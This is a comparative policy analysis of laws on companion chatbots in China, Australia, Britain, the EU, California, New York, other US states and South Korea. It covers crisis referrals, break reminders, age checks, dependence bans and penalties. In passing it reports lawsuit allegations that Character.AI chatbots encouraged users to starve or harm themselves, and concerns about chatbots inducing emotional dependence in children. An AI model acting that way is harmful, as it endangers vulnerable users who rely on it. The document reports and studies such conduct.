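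Companies often cannot say how well their safeguards work. eSafety asked the four companion services for the error rates of the tools they used to detect harmful material. Chub AI had none. Nomi used to have figures for some tools but no longer recorded them. Chai gave only ratings of "high", "medium" or "low", and Character.AI said its methods did not produce error rates, though it did run other accuracy tests. A law that requires "reasonable measures" is hard to enforce if nobody has measured how well the safeguards work.

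There are few outside tests of chatbot safeguards. In October 2026 Kentucky released a fuller version of its complaint against Character.AI, which alleges that chatbots encouraged users to starve or harm themselves in 2025. Oberoi (2026) tried to reproduce the behaviour for *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* but could not. Safeguards the company had added since the alleged incidents may have worked. But one reporter's test is weak evidence about a service with millions of user-made characters, especially since safeguards can weaken over long conversations.

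*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, examined about 47,000 conversation turns to see how chatbots respond to vulnerable users. Replika and Character.AI users donated their transcripts. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 110 participants talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that the researchers had set up with memory and minimal instructions.

| Chatbot | Users | Conversations | Turns | Typical response to vulnerable users |
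|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 110 | 386 | 14,386 | Advice and suggestions |
| Character.AI | 47 | 98 | 6,304 | No dominant response |
| Replika | 45 | 47 | 26,492 | Follow-up questions and warmth |

An AI model sorted the users' messages into five categories, such as distress about an outside event or a request for help, and the replies into seven, such as advice, emotional validation, and pushback or referral. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would best explain observed behaviour, to estimate how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message. When users expressed inner distress, GPT-4.1 was 25 percentage points more likely than Character.AI to offer practical help, and 30 points more likely than Replika.

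GPT-4.1 also changed over the four weeks. It asked distressed users fewer follow-up questions, and when the distress came from within, it more often set boundaries or referred them to outside help. The easiest way to check a crisis protocol is to send a chatbot one alarming message and grade the reply, but that test would miss a change like this.

The study cannot show whether companies are keeping their promises or obeying the law. People chose which conversations to donate, and the GPT-4.1 chatbot was not the ChatGPT that the public uses, so the differences may partly reflect who took part and how. The transcripts come from research published in 2025, before California's law took effect. The automatic labelling found only about a third of the replies that human coders classed as pushback, boundary-setting or referral. This category, which the study measured least accurately, includes referral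 to a crisis service, the only response that both New York and California require.

*The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic AI services, three Western (Nomi, Replika and Ani, a character in xAI's Grok) and three Chinese (Maoxiang, Zhumengdao and Xingye). All six allowed the company to train its models on what users typed. Only Grok, Maoxiang and Zhumengdao offered a way to refuse, and Zhumengdao required users to contact the company to do so.

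Some of the documents contradicted each other. Grok's terms let the company share users' content for "any purpose", which conflicted with its privacy policy. The researchers also argue that opting out of training means little if the terms give the company permanent rights over the same conversations.

These services had already adapted parts of their documents to local law. Grok had a separate privacy policy for Europe, and all three Chinese services promised to label AI-generated content, as Chinese rules require. But the Chinese and non-Chinese services treated private conversations similarly, despite quite different privacy laws. The sample is small, two researchers coded the documents by discussion without measuring how often they agreed, and most of the versions date from 2025 or earlier. The Chinese services have since come under the Measures, which limit training on sensitive information.

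Nomi's terms allow the company to use what people have told their companions in the "financing, sale, [or] transfer" of the service. This clause looks more important since Character.AI put its users' chats up for auction.

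## Where the rules agree, where they differ, and why

By early December 2026, China, Australia, Britain, the EU, California, New York and the states whose bills resembled Oregon's had adopted or announced rules on emotionally engaging AI. Most have the same aims. The rules differ in which chatbots they cover, what a company must do when it doesn't know a user's age, and how much a violation can cost.

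In the table, F marks a rule in force, E a rule that is law but has not taken effect, and A a rule that a government has only announced or proposed. A dash means there appears to be no such rule specifically for chatbots. The Oregon group is Oregon, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho and Nebraska, whose laws all start in 2027.

| Provision | China | Australia | Britain | EU | California | New York | Oregon group |
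|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Continuous emotional interaction (F) | Chatbots that can produce age-restricted material (F); all chatbots (E) | Chatbots that search the web, share users' content or make pornography (F); the rest (A) | Any AI system (F); companions and general chatbots (A) | Chatbots able to meet social needs (F) | Chatbots that remember users and ask about feelings (F); almost any chatbot, for minors (E) | Narrow in Oregon; wide in Colorado, Idaho and Nebraska (E) |
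| Notice that it is AI | Yes, with a pop-up at signs of dependence (F) | – | – | By the first interaction, unless obvious (F) | If users might be misled (F) | At the start and every three hours (F) | Yes, repeated every three hours for some or all users (E) |
| Breaks | Reminder after two hours (F) | – | Compulsory for under-18s, length undecided (A) | – | Reminder every three hours for known minors (F); one hour at a time and two a day (E) | – | Reminder every three hours for minors in Oregon (E) |
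| Crisis protocol | Intervene and alert a guardian or emergency contact (F) | Offer crisis information (F) | – | – | Refer to a crisis service (F); parent or crisis line for children (E) | Refer to a crisis service (F) | Refer to a crisis service (E) |
| Sexual or romantic content for minors | No virtual partners (F) | Prevent explicit content or check ages (F) | Over-18s only (A) | – | Measures against explicit content (F); and against simulated romance (E) | No explicit content (E) | Measures against explicit content, and in Oregon against simulated romance (E) |
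| Emotional dependence | Ban on inducing it, at any age (F) | Duty to prevent it in children (E) | – | Ban on harmful manipulation (F); no features likely to cause dependence in minors (A) | Measures against encouraging it in children (E) | Ban on several features that encourage it in minors (E) | Measures against it for minors (E) |
| Age assurance | Identify minors (F) | If the chatbot can produce restricted material (F) | For sexual services and features (A) | Child's version unless the user is over 18 (A) | Child's version unless the company knows the age (E) | Listed features off until the company checks ages (E) | Estimates in Colorado and partly in Georgia (E) |
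| Enforcer | Internet regulator | eSafety (F); also private lawsuits (E) | Ofcom | National authorities | Private lawsuits (F); also prosecutors (E) | Attorney general | Private lawsuits in Oregon; varies elsewhere |
| Highest penalty | 200,000 yuan (F) | A$49.5 million (F); 5% of revenue (E) | £18 million or 10% of revenue (F) | €35 million or 7% of turnover (F) | $1,000 per violation or actual damages (F); $15,000 per child (E) | $15,000 a day (F); $25,000 per violation (E) | At least $1,000 per violation in Oregon (E) |

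### Each government extended its own older laws

Much of the difference in scope comes from the laws each government already had. China adapted its rules on video games, while Australia and Britain extended their online safety acts. The leading American states similarly tied their chatbot laws to limits on social media. Governor Hochul presented New York's 2026 chatbot law as building on the state's law against addictive social media feeds, according to LaCasse. Governor Newsom signed Adam's Law in a set of bills that also keeps teenagers off "addictive" social media, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*.

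A law written for one kind of service can fit another badly. Britain's Online Safety Act still doesn't cover some chatbots, although the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says it already covers the majority of the chatbots children use most.

On 8 December the government opened a seven-week consultation on closing this gap, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026). The consultation also covers image, video and audio generators and AI agents that act for a user. The regulations, which ministers plan to put to Parliament in 2027, would cover only illegal content.

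### Notices and crisis referrals

The duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine is the oldest provision in the table, and no chatbot death prompted it. The European Commission proposed its version in April 2021, almost three years before Sewell Setzer died. The versions differ in when and how often the notice must appear. Copying explains little of the similarity between them, except among the American states, because a notice is the obvious answer to the worry that people will mistake software for a person.

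Crisis protocols do look like a shared response to Setzer's death. All twelve American companion chatbot laws require them, as do the Chinese and Australian rules, and all of these came after he died. The AI Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, which lawmakers settled earlier, don't require them. China's duty to alert an emergency contact has no American equivalent, so its drafters probably addressed the same problem without copying the American text.

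The evidence of copying is better among the American states. Tobey and colleagues find that three of the twelve laws, those of Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, require companies to escalate their response when a user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. All three belong to the Oregon group. Nothing about the problem explains why only these states would require this, so the requirement more likely came from a shared text or lobbyist than from each state separately.

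### Two hours, three hours or undecided

The notices an adult would get during an unbroken four-hour conversation with a companion chatbot depend on where he is. In China, the service would remind him about the time after two hours and, on one translation of the Measures, again after four. In New York, the service would tell him at the start and after three hours that the chatbot is not human. In California, he might get no message, because the state's break reminders are only for minors and adults get a notice only if they could be misled into thinking the chatbot is human.

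The order is different for children. Connecticut and Washington require a notice every hour, while Oregon requires a reminder every three hours. From July 2027, California's default settings will end a child's session after an hour.

All eleven states on MultiState's June list use the three-hour reminder interval for at least some users, but none of the rules outside the United States does. The shared interval is good evidence that the states borrowed from each other. Its absence elsewhere suggests that foreign drafters borrowed at most the idea of a reminder.

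Britain's promised breaks could be stricter or weaker than most of these rules, because the government has not decided how long or how frequent they will be.

### Was Britain first to ban sexualised chatbots for children?

In the foreword to a July document from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, Liz Kendall, then Britain's technology secretary, claimed that Britain was the first country to bar children from sexualised chatbots. China had published its ban on virtual partners for minors in April. That ban took effect on 15 July, while Britain still has no regulations on the subject.

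The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Social media to be banned for under-16s* (2026) describes the British target as "romantic companion" chatbots designed to simulate sexual relationships or roleplay. China bans any virtual partner for minors, sexual or not, while a 15-year-old could probably still have a non-sexual virtual boyfriend under the British plan. Britain's claim to be first therefore depends on counting only bans aimed at sexual chatbots and on ignoring the Australian codes.

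British ministers may not have known about the Chinese ban, because not all summaries of the Measures mention it. Duball, in *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*, lists distress detection, crisis intervention and curbs on addictive use, but doesn't mention virtual partners. Inven Global's *China Announces Total Ban on 'Emotional Exchange' with AI* exaggerates, since the Measures allow emotional companionship for adults. Legislators who read only such summaries could easily copy, or compete with, a rule that China doesn't have.

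### Dependence and users of unknown age

Britain is the only jurisdiction in the table without a rule or proposal aimed directly at emotional dependence, though its planned breaks are meant to reduce attachment. Among the others, China published its ban in April 2026, and California, the EU, New York and Australia followed with laws or proposals between September and November.

Outside the American states, these rules share little wording. The Australian clause concerns simulated intimacy "in place of human relationships", the EU proposal concerns features likely to create dependencies, and New York lists forbidden behaviours. This suggests that governments were more likely responding to the same problem than copying the same text. The problem also extended beyond a few lawsuits. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) found that British children use chatbots more than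 adults do, and that both groups turn to them for companionship.

The spread of rules for users of unknown age is easier to trace. Britain's 2020 design code let companies either establish users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. California copied that choice into its own design code in 2022, and Adam's Law gives chatbot companies much the same choice. New York's 2026 law and the EU's KIDS Act proposal work in a similar way.

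Making the child's version the default is better evidence that rules spread than the bans on dependence are, because lawmakers had a simpler option. Eichen and Leong note that many other states protect minors only once a company knows, or has reason to know, their age. The evidence is strong for California but weaker for the EU, because the Commission had its own reasons for choosing this default.

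### What a violation can cost

Penalties and enforcers have converged least. A company with worldwide revenue of $10 billion could face a maximum fine of $1 billion under Britain's Online Safety Act, $700 million for breaking the EU's ban on manipulation and $500 million under Australia's new act. In China the maximum would be about $30,000. In California the total penalty depends on how many children a violation affects, and could reach $15 million for 1,000 children.

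These figures say little about how much companies fear each law, since China's largest platforms closed their custom characters despite the tiny fines.

### How fast the rules spread

One way to measure how fast a rule spreads is to count the time from the first adopter to the fifth. The comparison is fair only between adopters of the same kind, because many American state legislatures can act in the same spring.

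| Rule | Adopters counted | First | Fifth | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design codes | All binding codes | Britain, September 2020 | Vermont, June 2025 | 4 years 9 months |
| Design codes | US states | California, September 2022 | South Carolina, February 2026 | 3 years 5 months |
| Companion chatbot laws | US states | New York, May 2025 | By June 2026 | 13 months at most |
| Social media age limits | National laws and announcements | Australia, November 2024 | By March 2026 | 16 months at most |
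| Chatbot rules | National and EU announcements | Australia, September 2025 | EU and South Korea, September 2026 | About 1 year |

These counts could miss an early adopter, and including it would shorten an interval. Among American states, this would not matter much, because chatbot laws reached a fifth state at least three times as fast as design codes did.

The gap is wider when counted by legislative session. The fifth design code came in the fourth year after California's. Chatbot laws reached a fifth state in the first year after California's SB 243, when ten states joined New York and California.

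Industry opposition explains part of the difference. Companies fought the design codes in court, which forced legislators to redraft them. But they helped shape some of the chatbot bills and do not appear to have sued over any companion chatbot law yet.

The states that did nothing are better evidence of which mechanism was at work than the speed at which others acted. Ten states could have acted in one year because they all responded to the same deaths, or because they all had the same two laws to copy.

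### The states that did not act

Comparing only places with a rule exaggerates the effect of the shared trigger. Setzer's death was news in every American state, but 38 of the 50, including Florida, where he lived, had no companion chatbot law on 1 September. His death therefore cannot by itself explain why twelve states acted and the others did not.

Most states without a companion law considered chatbot bills. The Future of Privacy Forum counted such bills in 37 states in 2026, including all twelve states with companion laws, so about a third of the states that considered a bill now have a companion law. Several others chose narrower rules. Tobey and colleagues list Nevada, Utah, Illinois, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee and Vermont among the states that regulate only chatbots that offer, or claim to offer, mental health care. Arizona's governor vetoed that state's bill.

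The shared trigger therefore explains the timing better than it explains which states acted. Differences between states probably depend more on who was pressing for a bill, including campaigners and companies active in several state capitals, and on whether the governor would sign it. Nobody has yet tested this statistically, as Shipan and Volden did for smoking rules.

### South Korea is still drafting

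South Korea has as much reason to act as any of the seven jurisdictions. In a survey by the child welfare organisation Green Umbrella, 94.4% of children and teenagers said they used generative AI chatbots and 49.5% said they felt understood by AI (Yang, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes bill to shield children from AI chatbot dangers*). It also has a general AI law, the AI Basic Act, but the US International Trade Administration reports that the government is generally deferring fines under it for at least a year.

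In March a committee of South Korean lawmakers took up a bill that would penalise social media platforms that fail to verify ages and restrict algorithmic feeds for under-19s, according to The Star's *South Korea moves to curb social media algorithms for children* (2026). In June a member of the National Assembly, Jo In-cheol, proposed that chatbot companies verify ages, get a guardian's consent before a minor uses the service, and limit use when a minor or guardian asks. South Korea's game industry law already imposes very similar duties on game companies, so the proposal probably follows a domestic model, as in China.

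A July study by the National Assembly's research service, described in Financial News' *"Good job, I'm on your side"... AI that hooks children on emotions* (2026), contrasted Korea's after-the-fact rules with preventive ones in the United States, the EU, Britain, Australia and Norway. As the article describes it, the study did not mention China, whose rules had taken effect five days earlier and are among the closest to what the researchers wanted. If that description is complete, the omission suggests that lawmakers imitate countries whose standing helps them make their case.

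The clearest outline of the planned Korean law came on 30 November from a research group working for the Korea Media and Communications Commission. Seo (2026), in *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽*, an article on the news site iNews24, reports that the law would have a separate category for "relational AI" such as character chatbots. Companies would have to check ages, switch on protections for teenagers by default, respond to talk of suicide and avoid designs that cause emotional dependence. They could not obstruct users who want to stop. The law would set minimum duties, and government-approved industry codes would set the technical details, much as in Australia.

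Some suggestions at the meeting went further than any rule in the table. Kim Ha-na, a lawyer, argued that a family whose child died after talking to a chatbot would struggle to prove the company was at fault under current law. Kim proposed requiring companies to keep conversation logs, let users see them, and carry the burden of proof.

A lawyer for the chatbot company Wrtn replied that a statute could not sensibly specify every element of a chatbot's design and that self-regulation should come first. An industry body is already writing guidelines for character chatbots. Shin Hye-jin, a prosecutor, expected just the talks between ministries to take years.

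### Countries that chose guidance or other laws

Japan relies on guidance. Its 2025 AI Promotion Act works through advice, requests for information and public disclosure, without penalties for private companies, according to Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. They compare eight jurisdictions' policies and warn that companies' obligations depend on whether a government tackles a problem through law or through voluntary guidance, however thorough the guidance is. A Japanese guideline might lead companies to add crisis referrals, but a table of laws would not include it.

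Comparing only companion chatbot laws would also give an incomplete view of Brazil, India and Canada. In September 2025 Brazil passed a children's online safety law that, much like Britain's design code, covers digital services children are likely to use, so it could cover companions without naming them. India's 2023 data protection law will require companies to get a parent's consent before processing the data of anyone under 18. Canada's government introduced an online harms bill in 2024, but it lapsed when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. None of these events was a decision against regulating companions.

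How a government already regulates technology seems to predict its response to chatbots better than how much its children use them, though any pattern drawn from so few countries is tentative. The governments that acted first already had binding rules on children's use of games or social media, and an agency to enforce them. Japan, which generally prefers guidance for AI, has used it for chatbots too.

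### Forecasts of consensus and fragmentation

MultiState forecasts a "growing consensus" among the American states, while the Future of Privacy Forum forecasts an "increasingly fragmented" landscape. The table supports MultiState on notices and crisis referrals, and the Forum on scope and age assurance. It also shows that the consensus is mostly American, since the EU has no crisis protocol for chatbots and Australia and Britain have no specific duty to say that a chatbot is AI.

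Forecasts of fragmentation are almost bound to look right at first. At the start of 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions had a companion chatbot law, so they were identical in that respect. The first new laws had to make them less alike by Holzinger and Knill's measure of convergence, even if later laws closely followed the same model. Comparing the rules again after the American laws marked E have taken effect in 2027 will be a fairer test.

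Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that international coordination has not produced a single model of AI regulation, and that governments do not divide into two simple camps. Chatbot rules fit this pattern. California is closer to the EU on users of unknown age and closer to China on limiting children's time, but unlike either, it lets families sue.

In February, Singer and Sheehan described an American approach that relied on lawsuits and left companies to choose their safeguards, and a Chinese approach that prescribed safeguards and relied on a regulator. They were right that enforcement would stay different, but the two sides have since moved closer on how far the law should specify safeguards. New York now lists forbidden features and lets only its attorney general enforce the ban, and California sets default time limits for children. China dropped its demand that a human take over conversations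 about suicide and let companies decide how to intervene.
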